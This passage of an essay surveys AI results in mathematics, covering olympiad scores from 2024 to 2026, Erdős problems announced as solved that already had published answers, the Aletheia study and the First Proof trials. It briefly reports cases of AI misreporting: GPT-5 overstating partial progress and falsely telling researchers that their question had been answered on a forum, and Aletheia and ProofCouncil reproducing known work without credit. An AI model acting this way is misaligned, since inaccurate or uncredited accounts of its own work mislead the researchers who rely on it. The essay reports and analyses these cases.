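2. Multiply $a^{n-1} + b$ by *a* to get $a^n + ab$. This leaves the same remainder as $1 + ab$, which is *M* itself, so the remainder is 0. Since *a* shares no factor with *M*, it follows that *M* divides $a^{n-1} + b$. By the same argument *M* divides $b^{n-1} + a$. Hence it divides term *n* − 1 of the sequence.
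3. If the sequence has stopped changing by then, *M* must divide term *n* as well. But $a^n + b$ leaves the same remainder as $1 + b$, so *M* divides $1 + b$, and likewise $1 + a$.
4. *M* must also divide term *n* + 1, and $a^{n+1} + b$ leaves the same remainder as $a + b$. So *M* divides both $a + b$ and $(1 + a) + (1 + b)$, and therefore their difference, 2. As *ab* + 1 is at least 2, it equals 2, and *a* = *b* = 1.

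With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, *M* is 7. The fifth term, 35, is a multiple of 7, but the sixth is not. This repeats every six terms, so the sequence never settles on a single value.

Once we have *M*, the other steps take more diligence than inspiration. One way to find *M* is to set *n* = −1, even though the problem doesn't allow that value. The two expressions become $1/a + b = (ab+1)/a$ and $1/b + a = (ab+1)/b$, so *ab* + 1 appears in both. Chen noted that nobody seemed to know a solution that avoided *M*.

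AlphaProof found essentially this proof after running for days, though it proved the consequences of *M* dividing the terms before proving that *M* does. So a system built to write Lean came up with the necessary idea. The idea is also short enough for a guided search to come across. In a small test described in *AlphaProof and the IMO*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a general-purpose reasoning model from 2025, failed in about a dozen attempts but produced a valid proof after a hint to consider *ab* + 1, the short expression it had been missing.

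Problem 6 was much harder, and only five contestants solved it completely. It concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs. Human solvers first establish general properties of such functions and build on them. AlphaProof applied the equations repeatedly and worked through a long series of cases. *AlphaProof and the IMO* calls this solution disappointing because it gives little sense of why the result is true. The problem is a good example of how a machine can use long casework to partly replace an idea that people would need.

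### The 2025 contest

In 2025, general-purpose models did better than the specialised systems of 2024, without using Lean. An experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both finished within the contest's time limits. They solved the same five problems and missed the same one (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

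The term "general-purpose" again needs qualifying, because Google had given Gemini a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems and added general advice on IMO problems to its instructions, as Willison also records. Contestants ordinarily prepare in similar ways, but the public was not using this version of Gemini. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the same problems.

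The two companies had different graders. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score in a statement quoted by Dawn (2025) and said that graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. According to Liu, OpenAI's proofs were marked by former IMO medallists rather than by the IMO. Even grading by IMO coordinators could be informal that year. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of them recalls company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking for marks on the spot. Coordinators normally work from confidential marking schemes and consult one another to keep their marks consistent.

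Formal systems also solved five problems each. Harmonic's Aristotle combined a search for Lean proofs with informal reasoning and a geometry solver. It later formalised AI proofs of some Erdős problems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover completed its fifth proof only after the deadline.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that these scores were less informative than they seemed. It uses difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team. His scale runs in steps of five up to about 50.

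| 2025 problem | Subject | Rating | What it required, in Epoch AI's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One observation |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long routine calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Persistence with the obvious approach |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Work through a number of cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long argument |

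Five of the 2025 problems were no harder than ones that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. Problem 6 of 2024, which AlphaProof had solved, was rated 40 for difficulty. So although the new models' 35 points in 2025 beat the 28 points scored in 2024, the contest didn't establish that they were as capable as AlphaProof.

The easiest problem was to find how many lines of a certain type one can use to cover a triangular array of points. Chen solves it by observing that for larger arrays one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle, so only the smallest case needs checking. The models proved the same reduction with paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that the models lacked anything like human spatial intuition and needed extra time to compensate.

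In Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, solvers must find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and every column is left uncovered (Chen, *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, 2025). Leaving a diagonal uncovered and filling each row with strips takes 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. None of the language models that Epoch AI discusses found that number, and a full solution also needs a proof that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. Lean can't help much with finding the minimum, because the solver must have an answer before there is a correct statement to prove.

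This gap in difficulty limits what we can conclude from the tie between formal and informal systems. Any system that could solve the problems rated 25 but not the one rated 50 would have scored 35, so systems of quite different strength might have tied. The result does show that both approaches were good enough for problems of medium difficulty. General-purpose models wrote complete proofs without a kernel to catch their mistakes, which Epoch AI considers the real achievement because each model had only one submission. Systems built around formal proof solved the same problems, so the breadth of GPT and Gemini wasn't obviously an advantage at that level. Beyond that, the tie can't isolate the effect of breadth, because Aristotle also reasoned informally.

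### Perfect scores in 2026

At the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, seven of the 666 contestants scored a perfect 42, as did several AI systems. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their models Celia and dots-note-3.0. The rules were clearer this time. Companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had a set time to submit their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention.

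Deedy Das, an investor, tried the problems on four other models and reported that each scored 42 points. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot and Axiom Math, a start-up that works on formal proof. Das's test is weaker evidence than official grading, but other researchers obtained similar results under strict conditions. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of five models in which a complete proof earned seven points and one with a significant gap earned none. A different AI model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem, both in Anthropic's coding agent and in the AutoFyn harness.

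The harness mattered a good deal for weaker models. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, averaged 20.7 points in its provider's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, enough to move it up a medal band. But no weaker model solved Problem 3 in any of the eighteen runs, whichever harness it used. Repeated attempts and checking seem to help a model make full use of the ideas it can produce, up to some limit set by the model.

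*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) presents a harness that also solved all six problems by formal proof, working from Axiom Math's formal versions. The same harness passed the gold thresholds at the 2026 olympiads in physics, chemistry and informatics. This is some evidence of breadth, at least across school science, but it doesn't show whether knowing chemistry made the system any better at mathematics.

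NVIDIA's entry had a lower score but came with a far fuller account. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, started from the company's general model Nemotron 3 Ultra and trained two further versions on olympiad-style proofs. The system worked only in ordinary language, without Lean, other tools or the internet:

1. The three versions together wrote 384 attempts at each problem, following eight different sets of instructions. One set, for example, told the model to look for lemmas first, and another to look for counterexamples.
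2. The two specially trained versions judged every attempt eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments called it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passed, the models revised the best 16 in the light of the criticisms, for up to eight rounds.
4. All three versions then marked the surviving proofs on the IMO's scale, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

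The official graders gave the system 30 points, one above the gold threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. All four successful proofs were ready within 76 minutes. The whole run used about 4,800 hours of computing on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, so the elapsed time is a poor measure of the computation involved.

The system's own verifiers put its total score at about 32, and a separate panel of AI models agreed, but both had given credit to flawed proofs of Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot. If so, adding more judges of the same kind won't remove it. Lean would not have accepted a proof with a gap. When the researchers let the search continue after the deadline, it found a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven.

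### Contest problems and research problems

The IMO is especially useful as a test because its problems are new, which guards against contamination. PutnamBench, by contrast, consists of 672 formal problems from past Putnam competitions for North American undergraduates. When *AlphaProof and the IMO* appeared, shortly before the 2025 olympiad, the best system had solved 1.5% of them. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports solving all 672. However, published solutions to these problems are easy to find, and some may have been in the training data.

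New problems don't always need new ideas, however. Chen traces the trick of putting *n* = −1 in Problem 2 to an IMO problem from 2005. Contestants train for years to recognise when an old technique applies, but this is a different skill from inventing a technique.

Everyone also faces the same six questions and the same marking scale, which makes scores within one year reasonably comparable, although six problems are a small sample. Difficulty varies too much to compare scores between years, as the ratings for 2024 and 2025 show. Jiang and colleagues warn that results from different systems aren't directly interchangeable, because the systems vary in how much computing they use and in who translates the statements. In 2025 the organisers couldn't confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an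 international math competition*. Several systems now score the full 42, so the contest can no longer be used to rank the best of them.

The larger limitation is that contest problems differ from research problems. The setters draw on a fixed syllabus and choose questions that a well-prepared teenager can answer in an hour or two. A contestant therefore knows that a solution exists, takes a few pages at most and uses familiar tools, which narrows the search. In the terms of Gödel's letter, the problem is guaranteed to have a proof of small length *n*. A mathematician with an open problem doesn't know whether the statement is true, how long a proof might be or whether anyone has yet developed the theory it needs.

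Some olympiad problems require a little theory building. Problem 3 of 2024 is about a sequence in which each new number is the number of times the previous one has appeared so far. Chen solves it by picturing the sequence as towers of blocks and reasoning about their heights. *AlphaProof and the IMO* notes that in every solution its author had seen, the solver invented a similar bookkeeping device. AlphaProof made no progress on this problem, even with an extra day.

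High-quality research also takes months or years, as the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out after the 2025 results in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025). He listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a shortage of training data among the likely obstacles for AI, but allowed that some might soon disappear or already have. The difference between the contest and research was still clear in May 2026, when *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind agent that could use AlphaProof as a tool had solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, or about 2.5%.

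## Erdős problems announced as solved whose answers were already published

Olympiad organisers can be fairly confident that nobody has published answers to their problems, but a research problem may look open even though somebody answered it decades ago. This happens often with the questions of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of problems in them and in his letters. He offered prizes for many, from $10 to several thousand. When he died in 1996, nobody had gathered all the problems or their answers in one place.

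### What "open" means in Bloom's database

In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing Erdős's problems on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he built it for his own use and expected few visitors. He hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave the hard, interesting ones. In August 2025 he added a comment section, where professional mathematicians and amateurs started working on problems together.

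By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them "open". Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Such a search can easily fail. Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University, who co-wrote that paper, spent time as a graduate student on what is now Problem 490, and even recommended it to other students, before he found a solution from 1976. Its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", did not identify which problem it solved.

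### October 2025

The trouble in October began with a success on Problem 339. The problem concerns a set of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most *r* members. It asks whether the sums of exactly *r* different members must make up a positive share of all numbers. The question comes from a 100-page paper of 1980 that contains many other questions and has about 700 citations, so checking every citing paper by hand would take a very long time. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page. "[I]t just told me there was a reference," he told Scientific American.

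Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI accurately publicised this find as a good literature search. Meanwhile, Sawhney contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they ran GPT-5 on the rest of the open problems. Sellke announced in a thread on X that they had found solutions to ten problems, including Problem 339, and significant partial progress on eleven more.

Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades, according to The Decoder. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened, because GPT-5 had only found published solutions that he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, mocked OpenAI for believing its own publicity. The OpenAI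 researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

Much of the confusion came from the word "found", which can mean either working out a solution or looking one up. Sellke's announcement was true in the second sense, but Weil's phrase "previously unsolved" ruled that sense out.

The paper by Bubeck and colleagues, which appeared on 20 November with Weil among its fourteen authors, describes the results accurately. It lists ten problems for which GPT-5 located a published solution, although the solution to 883 covers only the second of two parts. It also lists ten cases of partial progress, where the thread had eleven, and credits GPT-5 with noticing a misprint in Problem 1041 and with a new idea for Problem 848. Sawhney and Sellke settled 848, a new result, by combining that idea with earlier suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site, so GPT-5 did not solve it autonomously.

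### From a query to an old paper

For each problem, Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and the same instructions to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, despite the "open" label. For the larger runs, they also used GPT-5 to filter the responses. They saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. But in a separate experiment in the same paper, it falsely told two computer scientists that one of them had once asked their question on a public forum and received an answer.

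Problem 515 shows what a successful search involved. It dates from 1961 and concerns *entire* functions, which are functions of a complex number given by a power series that converges everywhere. Suppose *f* is one of these and isn't a polynomial. Erdős asked whether there must be a path $\gamma$ running off to infinity along which

$$\int_\gamma |f(z)|^{-\lambda}\,|dz|$$

is finite for every $\lambda > 0$. For $f(z) = e^z$ the positive real axis will do, since the integral of $e^{-\lambda x}$ from 0 to infinity is $1/\lambda$. The question is whether every such function has a suitable path.

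GPT-5 found the answer in a paper from 1984 that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. That paper is about integrals of $e^{-F(z)}$, where *F* is *subharmonic*, meaning that its value at any point is at most its average over a circle around that point. The connection takes three steps:

1. If *f* is entire, then $\log|f|$ is subharmonic. This is a classical fact.
2. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change that, so $F = \lambda\log|f|$ is subharmonic too.
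3. For this *F*, $e^{-F} = |f|^{-\lambda}$, which is exactly what Erdős wanted to integrate.

One complication was that $\log|f|$ drops to minus infinity where *f* is zero, which some definitions of "subharmonic" don't allow. Sawhney and Sellke had to check which definition the 1984 paper used, and GPT-5 pointed them to the passages that showed this. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection to Erdős's problem on page 27.

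Other searches had different obstacles. The answer to Problem 1043, about the shadows that certain regions in the plane cast on a line, was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke. Even the published review of that paper did not mention it. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For Problem 750, the old paper proved something slightly different from what Erdős had asked. It showed that any *m*-vertex piece of a certain infinite network contains a large part that splits into two groups with no links inside either group. Erdős had asked for a single group without internal links, containing nearly half the vertices. GPT-5 observed that the larger of the two groups is enough, which is an easy step but not one a keyword search would have supplied.

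### Problems 333 and 397

People were more careful after October, but the same mistake was still easy to make. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were.

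Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 on Christmas morning, believing it was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved without help. The problem is about writing numbers as sums of two members of a set *B*. A set with *b* members gives at most $b^2$ such sums, so covering every number up to *N* takes at least about $\sqrt{N}$ members. Erdős asked whether far fewer members are always enough when only a sparse set of those numbers has to be covered.

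A few hours later another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had answered this himself in 1977. He and Donald Newman had proved that almost any set of about $N^{0.6}$ numbers up to *N* still needs a *B* with at least about $\sqrt{N}/2$ members. Such a set is very sparse when *N* is large, and a familiar method combines sets of this kind into one infinite counterexample. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the correction came from a Google DeepMind team whose AI agent had already found the paper. The team was puzzled that Erdős's theorem was older than his question. Barreto accepted the correction, said it was "quite gut-wrenching" to have now made this mistake twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

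Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients

$$\binom{2m}{m} = 2,\ 6,\ 20,\ 70,\ \ldots$$

and asks whether a product of some of them can equal a product of different ones in only finitely many ways. The answer is no. One such coincidence is

$$\binom{6}{3}\binom{8}{4}\binom{100}{50} = \binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{6}\binom{98}{49}$$

and it belongs to an infinite family. For any *k* from 3 upwards, the values *k*, $2k-2$ and $8k^2-8k+2$ on the left match $k-1$, $2k$ and $8k^2-8k+1$ on the right. Finding the family takes some ingenuity, but checking it needs only the formula for the ratio of one central binomial coefficient to the next.

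Google DeepMind's agent found this family in December. GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's system Aristotle later found the same one independently, and Aristotle formalised the proof in Lean. Then somebody noticed that the problem was essentially a question from the 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. One person in an online discussion of that test had called the question "too easy". The Lean proof was still correct, but Lean does not check whether a result is new.

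### Problem 728

Barreto and Price's next success has held up better. Problem 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors and asks how large $a + b - n$ can be when $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, records how they arrived at the solution:

1. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a formal proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an argument in ordinary language, and Aristotle had turned it into Lean.
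2. Bloom's site stated the problem vaguely. Its users discussed what Erdős had probably meant and concluded that Barreto had solved only an easier version.
3. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed on. It produced an extended argument, and by the next day Aristotle had a formal proof.
4. Some people thought that a person had contributed a mathematical observation to the second proof. Barreto explained that nobody had, and Terence Tao vouched for this.
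5. The user who had corrected the claim about 333 searched for an earlier solution and found none.

People on the site helped decide what the question was but not how to answer it, so Problem 728 counts as an autonomous result.

The proof sets $n = 2m$, $b = m$ and $a = m + k$. The condition then becomes that $\binom{m+k}{k}$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$, with *k* growing in proportion to the logarithm of *m*. For $m = 3$ and $k = 2$ this works, because 10 divides 20. For $m = 4$ and $k = 2$ it fails, because 15 doesn't divide 70. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime *p* divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. In base 3, 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 has no carry, so 70 isn't divisible by 3, while 15 is.

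The task is therefore to find an *m* that produces many carries in every small base, while none of $m+1, \ldots, m+k$ is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. The proof counts the values of *m* between *M* and $2M$ that fail either requirement. For large *M*, there are fewer failures than numbers in the range, so at least one *m* works.

The AI proof of Problem 728 is sound and uses a familiar kind of argument. The mathematician Carl Pomerance had used the same theorem about carries in 2015 to study closely related questions. When people on the site asked him about the new proof, he said he could probably get a similar result by adapting his earlier argument. He then wrote it up and proved slightly more than the AI had. Within a week of the AI proof, AI systems also solved Problems 729 and 401, which needed only modifications of the same argument. Liu classes 728 among the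 open but minor problems that were solved with known methods.

### The Gemini study of 700 problems

Individual cases like these don't tell us how often an AI's solution is correct, or how often it is new. Feng and colleagues provide the best early figures because they also reported their failures. From 2 to 9 December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language, and this reduced the 700 responses to 212 candidates. Mathematicians then graded the candidates. They found 12 too ambiguous to mark and divided the other 200 as follows:

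- 137 were fundamentally flawed
- 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask
- 13 correctly answered the intended question

The 50 show that the wording of a problem can be unreliable. Aletheia usually interpreted a technical term differently from Bloom because it hadn't been told the site's conventions. Sometimes the site contained an error. The error in Problem 75 came from Erdős himself, who left out a condition in one paper that he included in others. Many of the misread problems had trivial solutions.

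Published accounts disagree on how many of the 13 were new because the paper changed. The first version, posted at the end of January 2026, counted five new solutions and eight old ones. A few days later one of the site's regular contributors, Wouter van Doorn, pointed out that he had posted the same construction as Aletheia's answer to Problem 935, in a comment on a different problem. The version of 5 February therefore gives four new and nine old:

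| Result, in the version of 5 February | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| New solution to one part | 654, 1040 |
| Aletheia's own solution, later found to exist already | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Published solution located by Aletheia | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Before the first version appeared, the number of solutions thought to be new had been as high as nine. It fell because the team and the outside experts it consulted kept finding earlier work. They found this search harder than checking the proofs.

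Even the new results were modest. Feng and colleagues thought none of the five they originally counted was enough for a research paper, and some were at the level of a graduate exercise. The solution to Problem 652 followed immediately from published results. They were most impressed by the solution to Problem 1051, which they called slightly non-trivial and of mild interest. It used a classical technique but didn't seem to follow any particular earlier argument. People later generalised it into a full paper with Gemini's help.

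They also argue that anyone who claims AI speeds up mathematics should count the time spent checking failures, such as the other 187 graded answers.

### The community register

Since early 2026 the main record of such work has been a public register that Tao started, where contributors classify each use of AI on an Erdős problem. It separates solutions from humbler uses of AI, such as searching the literature and formalising known proofs. Jiang and colleagues give its counts up to 30 June 2026:

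| Type of solution in the register | Entries |
|---|---|
| AI working alone | 57 |
| AI working alone, with comparable results in the literature | 24 |
| AI building on the literature | 37 |
| People and AI working together | 116 |

Of the 81 entries in the first two rows, 24 (about 30%) had a counterpart in the literature. Aletheia's rate was much higher, at nine out of 13, but its count includes problems where it only found an existing paper. The collaborations make up the largest row, but they are the least useful for testing the necessity claim because they aren't autonomous results.

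At first, AI helped mainly by searching the literature. Scientific American reported that it had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly in this way. By August 2026, Bloom's site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

### How new is a solution?

"Already known" and "new" are too coarse to describe these cases. It is more useful to think of a scale with four levels:

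- *copying*: reproducing a known solution, with or without saying where it came from
- *finding*: recognising that a published result answers the question
- *recombining*: putting known methods together in a way that nobody had published
- *a new method*: introducing a technique that others can use on further problems

Copying an answer requires only memory, but it can be hard to detect. Problem 1089 is to find how many points in a high-dimensional space are needed to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Two mathematicians had answered it in a passing remark in 1981, apparently without realising that Erdős had posed it. Aletheia's log has no record of it opening that paper, but contains many references to the sequel. Feng and colleagues think it very likely that the model had learned the answer in training and reproduced it without credit, which they call "subconscious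 plagiarism".

A system that independently rediscovers a result, though, has shown the same ability as the person who found it first. Problem 935 is the clearest example. Aletheia never opened the page with van Doorn's comment, and he wrote it after the model's training data cutoff, so the model can't have copied it from him. But the construction relied on facts that experts know well, so Aletheia's success is evidence of competence with standard material, regardless of who published first.

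Bubeck and colleagues believe that their searches for published solutions took "a genuine understanding of mathematics". I think that is a fair description of the search for Problem 515, in which GPT-5 had to connect two statements with hardly a word in common and then deal with a point about definitions. But all of this was complex analysis. The search for 1043 also took some German, which many mathematicians once learned in order to read papers. Finding a forgotten paper in unfamiliar terminology seems to require breadth across mathematics and the languages it is written in, which is much narrower than competence at most kinds of intellectual work.

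Sawhney and Sellke could check a suggested reference fairly easily, so GPT-5 could make many bad suggestions without doing much harm. A specialised search tool might therefore do the job as well. Jiang and colleagues mention two search engines for theorems, Matlas and TheoremSearch, but say that recognising when two statements mean the same thing is still an unsolved problem for such tools. Running them on the ten problems from October 2025 could show how many of the papers they find.

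Problems 728 and 1051 are good examples of recombining. If recombining counts as discovery, these results refute the strong form of the necessity claim, since nobody would say that GPT-5.2 or Gemini could do most intellectual work at a skilled human level. They do not refute the weaker form, because although Aristotle was built for mathematics, the argument for 728 came from GPT-5.2 Pro, a general-purpose model.

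Most mathematicians spend most of their careers recombining known methods. Pomerance's follow-up note, for example, extends his own earlier argument, and we wouldn't normally say that it contains no discovery. A defender of the strong form could reply that recombining known methods isn't real discovery, but would then have to accept that the necessity claim is about a small fraction of published mathematics.

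None of the solutions described so far introduced a new method. The unit-distance proof is a better candidate, since mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems within days. The claim that discovery needs general intelligence may be most plausible for new methods, because a system has fewer examples to imitate. But the line between inventing a method and recombining existing ones is blurred. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which Bloom co-wrote, points out that even experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work.

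### Why nobody can prove that a result is new

An earlier paper is enough to show that a result is old, but no search can show that it is new, because the searcher may have missed a paper. The answers to Aletheia's problems turned up in a passing remark, a graduate thesis, a contest discussion and a 2014 blog post that gave a nearly complete answer. One of them had first been proved in work that its author never published. Feng and colleagues find it highly plausible that people had also discovered the remaining "new" solutions years ago and hadn't thought them worth writing up. They describe their count of new results as an upper bound.

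There is no sharp line between a published answer and an unpublished one, so someone has to judge which missing steps are short enough to ignore. The 1984 paper answers Problem 515 only after a substitution, and the old result on Problem 750 needs a further step. If we allowed enough further steps, every theorem provable from published axioms would already be "in the literature".

A failed search is still evidence. Suppose that the chance of an earlier solution is *q*, and that a search would find one that exists with probability *s*. If the search finds nothing, the chance that an earlier solution exists falls to

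$$\frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}$$

For example, this is about 17% when $q = 0.5$ and $s = 0.8$. A second, independent search of the same quality would reduce it to about 4%.

But searches by similar models are unlikely to be independent, since a paper that one model misses because of its odd terminology may well escape another. After October 2025, Bloom, Tao and others began to post failed AI searches on the site, and Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. Problem 333 shows that such searches can miss a published answer. Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 about every problem listed as open, apparently including 333, but it isn't among their finds, even though the answer had been in print under Erdős's own name since 1977.

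Other collections have also listed answered questions as open. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a set of open research problems, removed a question about groups during a review of an earlier version because its answer was already in the literature.

Human mathematicians can't prove that their results are new either, yet they seldom turn out to have repeated a published one. Feng and colleagues suggest that AI often does so with Erdős problems because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them. If they are right, an overlooked solution is much less likely for a famous problem, because a proof would have made its author famous and specialists would have cited it ever since.

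## Trials on fixed sets of unpublished and unsolved problems

Announcements of solved problems show that AI can sometimes prove new theorems, but they don't show how often it fails. In April 2026 Terence Tao described the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Later that year Tao named four faults in most of the published evidence: reporting bias, hidden costs, unclear human help and contamination.

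*FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, adds a fifth, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. This matters most for the necessity claim, because a fair comparison of narrow and broad systems requires shared problems.

Researchers can avoid most of these faults by fixing a set of problems in advance and reporting every result. In 2026 the main trials of this kind were First Proof, which uses mathematicians' own unpublished results, and FrontierMath Erdős, which uses open problems. OpenAI's large release of papers in October was not a controlled trial, but the company said roughly how many problems it had attempted.

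| Fault | First Proof, February | First Proof, June and October | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | Remains | Avoided | Avoided | Partly avoided |
| Hidden costs | Remains | Avoided | Avoided | Partly avoided |
| Human help | Remains | Avoided | Avoided | Partly avoided |
| Contamination | Partly avoided | Partly avoided | Partly avoided | Unclear |
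| No comparison of models | Remains | Avoided | Avoided | Remains |

### First Proof

Mathematicians often prove small results on the way to a larger one and don't publish them for months. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions about such results from their own research and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. No proof was longer than five pages. A model couldn't have memorised the answers, since nobody had published them.

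This first round had few other controls. Anyone could take part, participants ran their own systems, and the organisers didn't grade the results. Liu reports that experts judged about five of the OpenAI model's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. But OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that its staff chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. The company also passed the model's work back and forth with ChatGPT to check it and improve the style. Choosing the best attempt is a form of checking, so the staff deserve some of the credit.

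For the June round Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran all the tests themselves:

1. Mathematicians contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They wrote down in advance what was new about each proof and how hard it had been to find.
2. They tried the problems on several public models, under an arrangement that stopped the providers from keeping the questions. The organisers dropped two problems because a model had found a short route from existing literature.
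3. Each of four AI systems received the ten chosen problems and had 24 hours to answer, with no further human input.
4. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees for each.

A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a second check.

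Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness that an academic team built mainly around GPT-5.5 Pro. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports six passes at about $350 per problem. GPT-5.5 Pro alone cost about $12 per problem and solved four of the nine problems on which the paper compares the two.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to how well AI would do on it. Larry Guth estimated that he had spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on his geometry problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks and needed their different kinds of expertise, but one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

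Another problem concerns a list of weights that add up to 1. Suppose we pick each weight independently with probability *p*. For which *p* do the picked weights total at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the list? This fails for *p* = 0.6, because with two weights of ½ we would have to pick both to reach 0.6, and the probability of that is only 0.36.

The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had proved the inequality for every *p* up to $10^{-46}$ by connecting it to a conjecture about sums of real numbers that is still only partly solved after almost 40 years. They considered this connection the main novelty, and thought that spotting it took wide knowledge as well as a nice idea. ProofCouncil did not make this connection, even though its main tool was a case of the same conjecture in different notation. It found counterexamples for every *p* between ⅓ and 1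 except ½, and it proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k* and, when *k* is at least 6, for *p* = 2/*k*. The 2/*k* result appears to be new. So the system passed, and perhaps went beyond the contributors in one respect, without making the connection for which broad knowledge should have been most useful.

Keeping answers unpublished doesn't entirely prevent contamination. Richard Schwartz had recently published a proof that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he posed a version about a different class of maps, so that the published theorem didn't apply directly. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, while somebody who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places and used his labels,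 but didn't cite it.

A third round in October allowed proofs of up to 12 pages and gave negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave blank any question they couldn't solve. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the scores on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) identifies the base models.

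| System | Base model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
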